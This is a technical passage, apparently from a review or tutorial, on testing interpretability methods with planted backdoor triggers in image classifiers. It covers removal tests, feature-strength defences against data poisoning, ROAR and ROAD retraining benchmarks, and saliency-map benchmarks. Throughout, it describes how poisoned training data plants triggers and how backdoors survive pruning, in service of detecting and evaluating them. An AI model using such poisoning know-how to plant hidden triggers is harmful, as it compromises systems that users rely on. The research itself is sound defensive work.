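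This protection has two drawbacks. First, the representation moves by 8.5 instead of 6.8, and the move grows as the overlap increases. If r̂ lay entirely within the protected directions, u would be zero and the formula would not work. Second, the trigger still affects the protected activation, which is 3 for the clean version of A and 6 for the triggered version. This can be informative in a removal test, because if the backdoor stops working even though the natural directions are protected, it did not depend on the shared part alone.

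Kim and colleagues also measured how much the edit changed the model's output probabilities on ordinary prompts. The equivalent for an image classifier is to compare all the class scores before and after the edit, on clean images from every class. If the edit changes the scores much more than removing the control direction does, it has probably damaged something besides the backdoor.

### Backup routes

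A network may represent the trigger in several places, so removing it from one leaves the others intact. In the transformer study, subtracting the direction from the class token alone restored the correct class for 21.3 percent of triggered images, compared with 53.8 percent when it was subtracted from all tokens. Information about the trigger in the other tokens could reach the class token at a later layer, which may explain the difference.

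To look for a backup route, a tester can estimate the trigger direction again in the edited network and remove the new estimate too. If the attack success rate falls only after the second removal, the first left a backup route working. The tester can also add the original direction to clean images. If this produces the target class but removing the direction doesn't stop the trigger, the direction is enough to activate the backdoor but not necessary.

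A low success rate after removal doesn't rule out a dormant route either. Iwahana and colleagues also tried pruning, which means switching off the activations that their estimated shift changed most. On German traffic signs, this lowered the success rate of a patch trigger from 100 to 0.3 percent, but the rate rose to 98.8 percent when they trained the pruned network further on clean images. The network could not have relearned the backdoor from images without triggers, so pruning must have left part of it in place. With a warping trigger, however, the rate fell from 70.0 percent after pruning to 47.0 percent after further training.

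## What retraining without the feature shows

The tests so far change an image or a trained network and then measure how the network responds. A tester can also change the training data and train a network from scratch. For the red square, the tester could drop the 500 images that contain it and train on the other 49,500, or keep all 50,000 and paint over the square.

Both procedures show what a new network can learn from the changed data, which may differ from what the original network does. Suppose a network recognises cows by the grass they stand on. A new network trained with the grass covered in every picture may learn the animal's shape and reach the same accuracy. This result shows that the pictures contain another way to predict the label, but not that the original network ignored the grass. To test whether it used the grass, the tester has to run the original network on test pictures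 with the grass covered.

Since ordinary test images contain no trigger, the tester has to judge the new network by its attack success rate.

Dropping the images removes about 450 false labels along with the squares. Painting over the squares keeps those false labels in the data but removes the only visible feature that predicts them, which makes training harder. In a clean-label attack with undistorted images, painting over the trigger barely affects training, even if the original network used the trigger.

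### Feature strength

Dropping every image with a feature gives a single before-and-after comparison. Khaddaj and colleagues instead measured how a network's response grows with the number of such images. They define the output function of a feature as

g(k) = average output on images with the feature, for networks trained on exactly k images that have it

The average is over many random training sets, none of which contain the image being tested, so memorising that image can't help. The output is the margin, which is the score of the image's label minus the highest score of any other class. A poisoned frog has the label "class 0", so a positive margin on it means that the backdoor works. Feature strength is the change in the margin from one more training image with the feature:

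s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A rare dog breed should be a strong feature because each extra picture of it helps a lot, while sky and grass should be weak features.

To measure the strength of the red square, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 networks, each on a random half of the poisoned CIFAR-10 data, and grouped them by how many red-square images their half contained. The margin on images with the square rose steadily with that number, while the margin on images without it stayed flat. Each network took about 40 seconds to train, and training all 100,000 took roughly a day on 16 GPUs.

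Random halves cover only a narrow range of k. On average they contain 250 of the 500 red-square images, with a standard deviation of about 11, so nearly all the networks were trained on between 215 and 285 of them. The experiment therefore measures the slope of g near k = 250 and gives no information about how the backdoor first appears.

### Estimating strength without training again

Anyone searching for an unknown trigger has to compare an enormous number of possible features, and can't run a separate experiment for each. Khaddaj and colleagues used a linear approximation called a datamodel. For each image z, it gives every training image i a weight w(z, i), and predicts the margin on z by adding up the weights of the images in the training set:

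margin on z ≈ sum of w(z, i) over all training images i in the set

They fitted these weights once, using the 100,000 trained networks. After that, estimating the strength of any feature only requires averages. Because all the training sets are the same size, including one more image with the feature means leaving out one without it. The expected change in the margin on z is therefore

(average weight of images with the feature) − (average weight of images without it)

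The strength is the average of this difference over all images z that have the feature. Suppose a red-square image raises the margin on another red-square image by 0.020 on average, and an image without the square raises it by 0.001. The strength is then 0.019.

The estimate's accuracy depends on how well the linear approximation fits. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that the estimate's error is at most proportional to √ε · n^(1/4), where ε is a limit on the datamodel's mean squared error and n is the number of training images. With 50,000 images, n^(1/4) is about 15, so the bound is loose unless the datamodel is very accurate. In practice, the estimates for poisoned images closely followed the strength measured directly.

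They then checked whether the estimates separate poisoned images from clean ones in the eight attacks described earlier. They measured this with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned image gets a higher value than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 50 percent. The AUROC was between 97.0 and 99.9 percent in seven of the eight attacks. One of the 99.9 percent results was for the least successful attack, which changed the prediction to the target class for only 15.7 percent of triggered images. A trigger can therefore have a clear effect on a network's scores while rarely changing its predictions.

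This check used the true list of poisoned images, so it can't be used to find them. It also doesn't fully test the method's assumption that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. A high AUROC shows that adding triggered images affects other triggered images more than clean ones, but a natural feature shared by the same number of images could still be stronger.

### A heavily used feature with almost no strength

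In the remaining attack, the AUROC was only 60.9 percent, although the attack success rate was 96.4 percent. This was a dirty-label attack at a poison fraction of 5 percent, so each random half contained about 1,250 triggered images, enough that a few more or fewer no longer changed the margin. When Khaddaj and colleagues repeated the experiment with random subsets of 30 percent, which contain about 750 triggered images, the AUROC rose to 99.34 percent.

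A made-up output function, g(k) = −5 + 10(1 − e^(−k/200)), shows how this can happen.

| Triggered training images, k | Margin, g(k) | Strength, s(k) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.00 | 0.0499 |
| 250 | 2.13 | 0.0143 |
| 750 | 4.76 | 0.0012 |
| 1,250 | 4.98 | 0.0001 |

The backdoor works best at 1,250 images, where the strength is lowest. Strength is the slope of the curve, while the trigger's total effect is g(k) − g(0). A strength near zero could mean that a feature has no effect or that its effect is already complete, so a tester should also check the margin or repeat the measurement with smaller subsets. The number of images isn't the only factor, since the other dirty-label attack at 5 percent, which used a different trigger, had an AUROC of 97.7 percent with ordinary halves.

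Saturation also weakens the argument for treating the trigger as the strongest feature. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that the margin must be low with no triggered images and high with all of them, so the slope must be large somewhere in between, but not necessarily at the k where they measure it.

### Dropping the suspicious images

To find poisoned images without knowing the trigger, Khaddaj and colleagues searched for the group of training images with the greatest estimated strength. No known algorithm solves this problem quickly in every case, so they used a local search. It starts with a random group, repeatedly swaps one image for another, choosing the swap that increases the strength most, and stops when no swap increases it. They ran the search 1,000 times for each of ten group sizes, from 10 to 5,120, and scored each image based on how often it was in the final group.

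These scores had AUROCs of 74.4 to 95.5 percent, lower than those of the estimates based on the true list. The team then dropped the 10 percent of images with the highest scores (20 percent for the saturated attack) and trained a new network. The table compares its accuracy on triggered images with that of four other defences. Without any defence, accuracy on triggered images ranged from 10.7 to 75.6 percent.

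| Attack and number of triggered images | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | SPECTRE | ISPL | Feature strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, first trigger, 750 | 19.7% | 31.0% | 20.2% | 86.2% | 85.1% |
| Dirty-label, first trigger, 2,500 | 12.9% | 13.6% | – | 85.8% | 83.1% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 750 | 48.9% | 78.2% | 45.3% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| Dirty-label, second trigger, 2,500 | 10.8% | 13.3% | – | 85.2% | 83.7% |
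| Clean-label, distorted, 75 | 82.8% | 85.4% | 80.7% | 85.9% | 83.7% |
| Clean-label, distorted, 250 | 51.1% | 85.6% | 51.2% | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 250 | 73.3% | 82.7% | 77.0% | 82.3% | 84.0% |
| Clean-label, undistorted, 500 | 56.8% | 71.9% | 52.3% | 71.3% | 84.7% |

The first three defences look for unusual images in the network's internal representation, and they often left the backdoor in place. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL) assumes that poisoned images don't help a network classify clean ones. It did slightly better than the strength-based defence in the first six attacks. Its assumption probably fails in the last two, because the poisoned images are undistorted and correctly labelled. Those two attacks still succeeded 9.9 and 26.1 percent of the time after ISPL, whereas none of the eight succeeded more than 3.6 percent of the time after the strength-based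 defence.

The strength-based defence removes a lot of harmless data. In one attack, it removed about 5,000 images to catch at most 75 poisoned ones. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points across the eight attacks.

To test where the backdoor came from, this experiment also needs a control that removes the same number of random images from the same classes. If the attack still succeeds after the random removal, the smaller training set can't explain why it failed after the targeted removal.

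### Remove and retrain

Dropping an image also removes everything else in it, which painting over the feature avoids. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used this idea to judge saliency maps, in a method called remove-and-retrain (ROAR). In every training and test image, the researchers replaced the pixels with the highest scores in the saliency map with the average colour. They then trained five new networks from scratch and measured their accuracy on the changed test images. Removing the pixels chosen by a good map should lower accuracy more than removing the same number of random pixels.

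Retraining was meant to keep unfamiliar replacement pixels from distorting the result. On ImageNet, replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels lowered the original network's accuracy from 76.68 to 0.5 percent. New networks trained on such images reached 63.53 percent, so the images still contained much of the information needed for classification. Judged by accuracy after retraining, three common types of saliency map were no better than random choice at identifying important pixels. Two methods that combine many noisy versions of a map, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did much better.

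Hooker and colleagues also tested ROAR on artificial data with 16 features of the form

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + noise

The label depends only on whether z is positive. Only the first four values of aᵢ differ from zero, so the other twelve features contain no information about z. When those twelve were removed first, the original model's accuracy fell quickly, but retrained models kept their accuracy until the removal reached the four informative features. Hooker and colleagues took this as evidence that retraining gives the right answer.

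The formula suggests instead that the twelve features can act as suppressors, helping a model cancel the disturbance η, which affects all 16 features. On this reading, the original model loses accuracy without the twelve because it uses them to cancel η. A retrained model can cancel η by combining the four remaining features, so it doesn't need the other twelve.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the one whose map they want to judge, and that accuracy may not fall until every redundant copy of a feature is gone. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, says that such tests don't directly assess the original explanation for a particular image. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still ranks ROAR among the more defensible tests, despite the computation it requires, because retraining controls for the network's unfamiliarity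 with the values that replace removed pixels.

### How a mask becomes a new trigger

Suppose a tester replaces the red square with a grey one in all 500 poisoned images and trains a new network. Every image with a grey square is labelled class 0, so the grey square's correlation with that label is 0.29, the same as the red square's was. The new network learns a grey-square backdoor. If the tester also replaces red squares with grey ones in the test images, the attack success rate will barely change, and the red square will look unimportant.

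Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this leak with mutual information. I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces the uncertainty about B. Let C be the class, M the mask that marks the removed pixels, and x′ the image after filling. Then

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side limits how well a retrained network can predict the class. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is the class information in the remaining pixel values, which is what ROAR should measure, and I(C; M) is the class information in the mask alone. The last term is the class information the mask would add to the filled image. If the filling makes the mask obvious, this term is zero, and all the class information in the mask leaks into the result.

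The mask for the red square contains about 0.033 bits of information about whether the label is class 0, out of a total uncertainty of about 0.497 bits. The amount is small because only 1 percent of images have a mask, but it's enough for a backdoor.

The leak can be much larger for saliency maps, because they mask part of every image. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks from CIFAR-10, without any pixel values, and it reached almost 80 percent accuracy, compared with 85 percent for full images. This may be partly because a map that highlights an object can trace its outline. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that retraining can give undeservedly high scores to methods that encode the label in the positions of the removed pixels.

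Under the general criterion in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024), a method of selecting features leaks the label if knowing that this method made the selection changes the label's probability. In the example, knowing that the tester covered a square raises the probability of class 0 from about 11 percent to 100 percent.

The leak is easy to avoid when the trigger is planted. A tester who has the original images can restore the pixels under the square. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) relies on the same principle and argues that recovered clean pixels add almost no information about the target class. If the square is always in the same corner, the tester can cover that corner in all 50,000 images. If its position varies, the tester can also add grey squares at random positions to the clean images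 until the squares are equally common under every label.

### ROAD

When the original pixels are unavailable, the replacement values should be hard to recognise. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that leakage is impossible if these values are drawn from the distribution of the missing pixels given the remaining ones, because the filled images then follow the same distribution as the originals. However, the argument assumes a fixed choice of pixels, and a saliency map chooses different pixels for each image.

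Rong and colleagues proposed an approximation that takes little compute, called noisy linear imputation. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours, with a weight of 1/6 for each of the four direct neighbours and 1/12 for each of the four diagonal ones. If neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise to hide the exact linear relationship. A network trained to find the replaced pixels made almost no mistakes when they were filled with a fixed colour, but far more when they were filled with this method.

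A red square on a frog would become a blend of the surrounding colours. A large square could still leave a noticeably smooth patch, so it's worth training a network to detect the filled areas here too.

The new filling also made ROAR more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight saliency methods by removing the most important pixels first, and again by removing the least important first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when the removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour, and 0.61 with the new filling.

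Rankings with and without retraining also became similar, with a correlation of 0.84 when the most important pixels were removed first and 0.94 when the least important were removed first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the correlations were 0.15 and 0.09. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining step and called the method ROAD, for remove and debias. Evaluating one saliency method took 33 seconds instead of 65 minutes.

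Without retraining, ROAD again tests the original network. The high correlations show that ROAD would rank these eight methods in a similar order with or without retraining, but not that a new network would need every feature the original uses.

### Better scores from less information

Even with a less visible filling, a saliency map can score well for reasons unrelated to the network. Song, Cha and Seo (2026) tested this in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* by blurring maps or replacing each value with the highest value nearby. Neither change uses the network or the image, so neither can add information about how the network works. This follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem that processing a signal can't increase the information it contains about its source.

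The 81 comparisons covered three image collections, nine types of map or baseline, and three removal rates. Lower accuracy counts as a better score.

| Test | Blurring lowered accuracy | Taking the highest nearby value lowered accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | 76 of 81 | 74 of 81 |
| ROAD | 78 of 81 | 76 of 81 |

The likely reason is the shape of the removed area. Networks retrained on bird photographs with a random half of the pixels removed reached 71.0 percent accuracy, but those retrained with a single random rectangle of the same area removed reached only 28.2 percent. Scattered pixels are easy to reconstruct from their neighbours, while a rectangle can hide a whole bird. Blurring a map groups its high values together, so the removed area looks more like a rectangle.

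Song and colleagues also give a counterexample with two pixels, each randomly 0 or 1, where the label equals the first pixel. One map marks the first pixel as important for half of the models and the second for the other half, so it contains information about the model. If the tester removes the marked pixel, a new model can still get 75 percent of the labels right. Processing the map so that it always marks the first pixel removes all its information about the model but lowers the new model's accuracy to 50 percent, which is a better score under ROAR.

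They recommend reporting how blurry a map is alongside its score. In a test of a trigger, the control should match the trigger's shape as well as its area, so removing 25 scattered pixels is a poor control for removing a 5-by-5 square.

### Evidence for another class

In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another way that ROAR leaves class information in the image. Many saliency maps give negative scores to pixels that count against the predicted class. ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so the negative ones stay.

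Suppose a curve appears in 80 of 100 pictures of class A and 40 of 100 pictures of class B. The curve is evidence for A, so the map gives it a positive score in pictures of A and a negative score in pictures of B. ROAR then removes it from the pictures of A and leaves it in those of B. Before the removal, a picture with the curve had a one-in-three chance of belonging to B, but afterwards every picture with the curve belongs to B. The removal has made the curve more useful for predicting B, and the new network can learn this.

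Cai and colleagues propose several alternatives. One ranks pixels by the size of their score, ignoring the sign. Another, KEAR, keeps the highest-scoring pixels and removes the rest, so a good map should give higher accuracy than random choice. Hooker and colleagues had tried this but found that it barely distinguished between maps. Cai and colleagues attribute this to mixing signed and unsigned maps in the comparison.

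They also replaced full retraining with brief fine-tuning of the original network. One version, KAFT-C, trains only the final classification layer, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR. Another test, |RAFT-C|, trains the same layer after removing the pixels with the largest scores of either sign. Both tests leave the earlier layers unchanged, so they stay closer to the original network than full retraining does.

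The table shows results for Integrated Gradients, a standard type of saliency map, with 90 percent of the pixels removed. STL-10 is a collection of photographs in ten classes.

| Test | A good map gives | MNIST: random, map | CIFAR-10: random, map | STL-10: random, map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Lower accuracy | 78.6%, 97.0% | 63.3%, 79.5% | 60.2%, 60.7% |
| KEAR | Higher accuracy | 78.6%, 99.0% | 63.3%, 83.9% | 60.2%, 72.0% |
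| KAFT-C | Higher accuracy | 32.9%, 96.5% | 19.1%, 31.6% | 15.3%, 36.3% |
| RAFT-C by size | Lower accuracy | 32.9%, 11.4% | 19.1%, 19.7% | 15.3%, 13.2% |

The map does worse than random choice in all three ROAR tests and better in all the tests that keep the highest-scoring pixels, though only slightly better on CIFAR-10 at this removal rate.

Cai and colleagues treat the good results for Integrated Gradients as support for their tests, because theory predicts that it should outperform the simpler maps they compared. This support is weak because the tests are supposed to establish how good a map is. On a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients was barely distinguishable from random choice.

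The tests that keep pixels can also leak information through the mask. They replace the removed pixels with a fixed value, so the positions of the remaining pixels may be enough to reveal a digit. Cai and colleagues defend fixed values by arguing that many maps measure importance relative to a particular baseline, which a different fill would not match. A tester may therefore have to choose between a fill that matches the map's baseline and one that hides the mask.

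### Patterns spread over many pixels

Removing pixels works poorly for faint triggers that cover the whole image. Even after a tester removes 90 percent of a CIFAR-10 image, about 100 pixels remain, and each may still contain part of the pattern.

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe a general form of this problem. If any one of several pixels is enough to separate two classes, accuracy falls only after all of them are removed, regardless of how a map ranks them. In an artificial test with 64 such features, they mixed increasing amounts of noise into the correct map, and neither ROAR's nor ROAD's results changed.

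GOAR shifts the whole image against the direction the map identifies, instead of removing pixels. This can leave an unnatural pattern that a new network could use to learn the class. A diffusion model, a type of image generator, therefore moves the shifted image back towards natural ones. Without that step, every map looked worse than random choice. The step takes three to four minutes for all of CIFAR-10 on one graphics processor, and Park and colleagues consider the added computation a significant limitation.

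For a known whole-image trigger, the direction is the trigger pattern, so a tester could subtract it from the poisoned images before retraining. The diffusion model, like an inpainter, should be trained on clean data.

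## Checking removal tests and saliency maps against planted features

Testers can check removal tests and saliency maps by planting a feature in the images. They know which pixels the feature occupies, and they can arrange the labels so that a network has to use it to be accurate. If a method misses the planted feature in an accurate network, testers have little reason to trust that method on unknown features.

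### How saliency maps work

A saliency map needs only a trained network and an image, so it takes much less compute than retraining. Gradient maps, Grad-CAM and SHAP are common types.

A gradient map measures how quickly the predicted class's score changes when each pixel changes slightly. Zhou and colleagues sum the absolute gradients of the three colour channels to get one number per pixel.

Grad-CAM uses the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a stack of coarse grids that respond to different patterns. In a ResNet, a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes grids of 7 by 7 cells. Grad-CAM uses gradients to weight each grid by how much it counts towards the class, adds up the weighted grids and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

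SHAP estimates each pixel's Shapley value. The version Zhou and colleagues tested does this by averaging gradients over blends of the image with other test images.

Gradients can miss a feature that a removal test would catch. Suppose a network adds 6 points to the class 0 score when the redness of a corner passes 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the corner contains a square of redness 1, a slight change in colour doesn't change the score, so the gradient is zero. Removing the square still lowers the score by 6.

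*Xplain* (Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2024) discusses this problem, known as saturation, in Integrated Gradients. Integrated Gradients averages the gradients over a series of images that fade in from a baseline, often a black picture, and multiplies each pixel's average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. A black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so it scores zero even if it belongs to a black trigger. Xplain is a modified version that adds noise along the way and includes the baseline a second time, but it still multiplies by the difference from the baseline, so a black trigger would score zero too.

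### Making sure the network uses the feature

Zhou and colleagues distinguish features that are fundamentally important to the model (F_C) from features that contain no information about the label (F_N). A good saliency map should put nearly all its weight on F_C, but the tester first has to know which features are in F_C.

A perfect correlation between a planted feature and the label doesn't prove that a network relies on that feature. A benchmark from 2020 placed dogs and birds on backgrounds that matched their class perfectly, and treated the background as the only correct thing for a saliency map to highlight. Zhou and colleagues trained a network on this data and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animals alone and on both together. The benchmark therefore hadn't proved that the network relied on the background, and a map that highlighted the dog could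 have been right.

Their solution is to make the original content less useful:

1. Take images from two classes. Keep each label with probability r and switch it to the other class otherwise.
2. Plant the feature according to the new labels, for example by putting a watermark on every image that is now labelled positive.
3. Train a network on these images and test it on new ones prepared in the same way.

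A network that ignores the watermark can achieve an expected accuracy of at most max(r, 1 − r). If r is 0.5, the original content contains no information about the new labels, so the limit is 50 percent. Such a network could exceed the limit by luck, but its chance of classifying at least 95 percent of 200 test images correctly is less than 1 in 10⁴³. If r is 0.9, the limit is 90 percent. A network at that limit would score at least 95 percent on the same test about 0.8 percent of the time, so one such result among 100 networks would be weak evidence that the network uses the watermark.

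In a dirty-label attack, a network that predicts the false labels on new images must be using the red square. A clean-label attack has no false labels, so high accuracy on the training data doesn't show that the network uses the trigger. The tester has to confirm that it does with a removal test before using the trigger to judge a saliency map.

### How much of the map falls on the feature

To score a map, Zhou and colleagues calculate the share of attribution that falls on the planted region:

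share = sum of |sᵢ| over the pixels in the region / sum of |sᵢ| over all pixels

Here sᵢ is the map's score for pixel i. The region includes every pixel that the manipulation could change in either class, because a network can also use the absence of a watermark as evidence.

The researchers collected photographs of bird species that are hard to tell apart, with 1,000 training images per species, and trained 100 ResNet-34 networks on pairs of species with r at 0.5. Each network was trained with one of five planted features: blurred edges, a darker centre, a stripe with shifted colours, a stripe of noise, or a text watermark. Seventy percent of the networks were over 95 percent accurate, so those networks must have used the planted feature.

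None of the five types of map consistently put nearly all its attribution on the region. SHAP did best, with an average of 69 percent on a region covering 40 percent of the image. A map that spread its scores evenly would have put 40 percent there, so SHAP's average was slightly less than halfway between that and a perfect 100 percent. The maps also often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

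However, expecting a share of nearly 100 percent may be too strict. With random labels, the pixels outside the region contain no information about the label by themselves, but they can help a network detect the manipulation. For instance, knowing how bright the rest of a picture is makes it easier to tell whether someone has darkened the centre. The surroundings then act as a suppressor, and using them can make a network more accurate. A text watermark is easier to recognise without its surroundings, so it provides a fairer test.

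SHAP also behaved most sensibly on watermarks. As the networks became more accurate during training, SHAP's share for watermarks rose consistently, while the trends for other maps and features were weak or noisy. SHAP also improved as the watermark's text became larger, but this is less useful than it sounds because people mostly need saliency maps to find features that are hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues then made the original content predict the label too, by raising r from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For a perfect network, the Shapley value sets a minimum for the planted feature's share. Adding the feature first raises accuracy from 0.5 to 1, a gain of 0.5. Adding it after the original content raises accuracy from at most r to 1, a gain of at least 1 − r. The average of these gains, divided by the total gain of 0.5, is at least 1.5 − r. The minimum share therefore falls from 100 percent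 at r = 0.5 to 50 percent at r = 1.

All 120 networks in this experiment were over 95 percent accurate. For watermarks, SHAP's share clearly fell as r rose, but it showed no such trend for the other four features, although SHAP is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

### Features that don't predict the label

Zhou and colleagues argue that the share of attribution on F_N should fall towards zero as accuracy rises, because relying on a feature that contains no information about the label can only cause mistakes. Their argument applies to maps meant to show which features improve performance. A network might still give a higher positive score to images with a white border, even though the border was added at random, and a map that highlighted the border would then describe the output correctly.

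The argument also assumes that the feature is uninformative in combination with others, which isn't true of the trigger in the all-to-all attack.

Their experiments on F_N used text. They gave random labels to 12,000 beer reviews and changed the articles in one half of each review to "a" or "the" depending on the label. In the other half, they changed all the articles to one of these words at random. The networks used attention, which gives each word a weight when combining the words into a summary of the review. All the networks were over 97 percent accurate, so they must have used the informative articles.

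When the informative articles were in the second half, they received an average of 12.0 percent of the attention over 11 training runs. The uninformative articles received about 12.6 percent, although they made up only 4.1 percent of the words. When the informative articles were in the first half, they received more attention than the uninformative ones on average, but the results varied greatly between runs.

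Clark and colleagues provide more recent evidence from images, using the cat and dog networks described earlier and others trained without the watermark. They made five types of saliency map for test pictures with and without the watermark. They then divided the average importance of the watermarked area by the average importance of the whole picture, so a value of 1 means the area is no more important than the rest.

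If the maps reflected what the networks had learned, this ratio should have been much higher for the networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs. But whether the test picture contained the watermark explained more than 45 percent of the variation in the ratio, while the watermark's role in training explained at most 3 percent. The maps highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without it, and resembled the output of a simple edge detector.

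Some of this highlighting may have been correct. When the team added watermarks to half of the test pictures, networks trained without watermarks became slightly worse at ranking dogs above cats, and their score fell from 0.90 to 0.87. But the score fell much more for networks that had learned to associate the watermark with dogs, and the maps barely reflected this difference.

The maps also gave much less importance to watermarks when Clark and colleagues represented bright pixels by low numbers instead of high ones, which changes the encoding but not what the picture shows. Any method that multiplies by the pixel's value, as Integrated Gradients does with a baseline of zero, is likely to have this problem.

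### Backdoor triggers as the known answer

In *What Do You See?*, an early use of backdoors to test saliency maps, Lin, Lee and Celik (2020) planted triggers in 36 networks trained on ImageNet photographs. Half of the networks had a single target class, and their trigger was a grey square 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide, placed in the bottom right corner or at a random position. The others had eight target classes and triggers of different colours, shapes or textures.

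For each of 100 test images, they drew a box around the part that the map highlighted. They measured the overlap between the box and the trigger as the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. They also restored the original pixels inside the box and counted how often the network returned to the correct class, which they call the recovery rate. The table shows averages over the 18 networks with a single target class.

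| Type of map | Overlap | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.46 | 74% |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.49 | 73% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.31 | 60% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.51 | 74% |
| Occlusion | 0.37 | 58% |
| Feature ablation | 0.40 | 71% |
| LIME | 0.43 | 82% |

The "guided" methods ignore negative signals when they calculate gradients. Occlusion covers the image with a sliding window and records how the output changes, while feature ablation does the same with fixed groups of pixels. LIME covers random combinations of regions and fits a simple linear model to the results.

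LIME had the highest recovery rate but only middling overlap. Lin and colleagues conclude that only LIME, of the seven methods, can uncover the whole trigger. But its average overlap did not exceed 0.70 on any of the 36 networks, so its boxes were often far from exact.

The recovery rate is a removal test, and it doesn't penalise a box that is too large. If a box 40 pixels wide contains a trigger 20 pixels wide, the overlap is 0.25, but restoring the box still removes the whole trigger. A box around the entire picture would restore the clean image and get a high recovery rate without locating anything. On a ResNet-50 with a small trigger in the corner, Grad-CAM had an overlap of 0.16 and a recovery rate of 100 percent. The overlap is therefore needed to show whether a map locates the trigger or just highlights a large area.

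Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, compared 16 methods on a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19. Their triggers were patches 64 pixels wide showing images such as a smiley or a clownfish. They blurred the patches' edges so that the networks couldn't learn to associate sharp edges with the target class. The four patches had success rates of 92 to 98 percent on the ResNet-50.

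They used 100 images with patches and calculated the correlation between each map and a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. For comparison, they did the same with an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector. Gradient maps, LIME and three other methods were modestly better on average.

The correlation is a strict measure. A map that highlighted exactly half of the patch and nothing else would show a person where the trigger is, but its correlation with the mask would be only about 0.69. The mask can also leave out features the network needs. Two of the four patches were meant to work on only one class. One of these is a green star that makes the network classify a wallet as an orangutan. The network has to recognise both the wallet and the star, so a map that highlights both is correct.

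These benchmarks disagree about which method is best. Occlusion ranked first in Casper and colleagues' benchmark but had one of the lowest overlaps in Lin and colleagues'. A gradient-based version of SHAP did best in Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, but a similar version wasn't among the methods that beat the edge detector on average. The benchmarks used different networks, features and scores, so one benchmark isn't enough to choose a method for a new task.

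### When a trigger is a sound known answer

Kumari and colleagues argue that a trigger's effect can depend on its position and the pixels around it. In their illustration, a trigger in the top right corner changes the prediction from "tree" to "forest", but the same trigger in the bottom right corner has no effect. A saliency map that highlighted the trigger in the bottom right corner would be wrong. A tester should therefore check that the trigger works in the exact position and images used to judge the map.

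They also trained networks with decoy patches. Training images with only the decoy kept their correct labels, while those with both the decoy and the real trigger had the target label. With small patches, the decoy alone had a success rate of 0.02 percent, compared with 98.35 percent for the real trigger.

Every poisoned image contained the decoy, so the decoy was correlated with the target label. Suppose 1,000 correctly labelled images from ten equal classes contain only the decoy, and another 500 poisoned images contain both patches. Then 600 of the 1,500 images with the decoy have the target label, or 40 percent, far above the usual 10 percent. The decoy is therefore a useful feature, even though it almost never changes the network's prediction. Kumari and colleagues report that the four existing methods they compared with Xplain gave the decoy too much importance.

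In another test, the backdoor worked only when both of two patches were present. Its success rate was 98.94 percent with both patches, but only 2.42 and 3.39 percent with the individual patches. The correct saliency map therefore depends on the image, because neither patch matters much without the other.

Kumari and colleagues conclude that only Xplain handled this case correctly. Their evidence for how well the maps identify triggers consists of example pictures, and their numerical comparisons used networks without backdoors. They also consider it an advantage that Xplain's maps highlight more of the area around the trigger. To find out whether that area affects the prediction, someone would have to change it while leaving the trigger in place.

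A network may also respond to patterns other than the planted one. If half of a patch is enough to activate the backdoor, a map that highlights only that half could be right but would score poorly against a mask of the whole patch. *Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) addresses this during training by searching for other potential triggers and limiting the network's response to them, which makes the planted pattern a more accurate reference for scoring maps.

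The trigger also hides the part of the image beneath it. If a square covers a frog's head, the network gains evidence for class 0 and loses evidence for "frog". Maps for the class 0 and "frog" scores may therefore highlight different pixels. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2024), the first version of the benchmark mentioned in connection with retraining, warns that the choice of output can distort comparisons between methods. How the tester then processes the map, for instance whether they keep negative scores or take their absolute values, can also distort these comparisons.

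Lin and colleagues note that people can build networks whose saliency maps highlight irrelevant regions. An attacker who controls the training could combine this with a backdoor, so a suspicious corner isn't necessarily harmless just because the map leaves it blank. Removing the corner and running the network again is a better test because it measures the output directly.

### Trying out a removal test

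Zhou and colleagues recommend that people train networks that are guaranteed to use a known feature, and check that their methods find it, before examining the network they care about. The same approach works for removal tests, especially when the tester will later have to replace an unknown feature with a grey or inpainted patch.

As a trial run with the red square, a tester could train one network on the poisoned data and another on correctly labeled data in which the square is equally common in every class. The tester then removes the square from test images in several ways and counts how often each network's prediction changes. The following results are made up.

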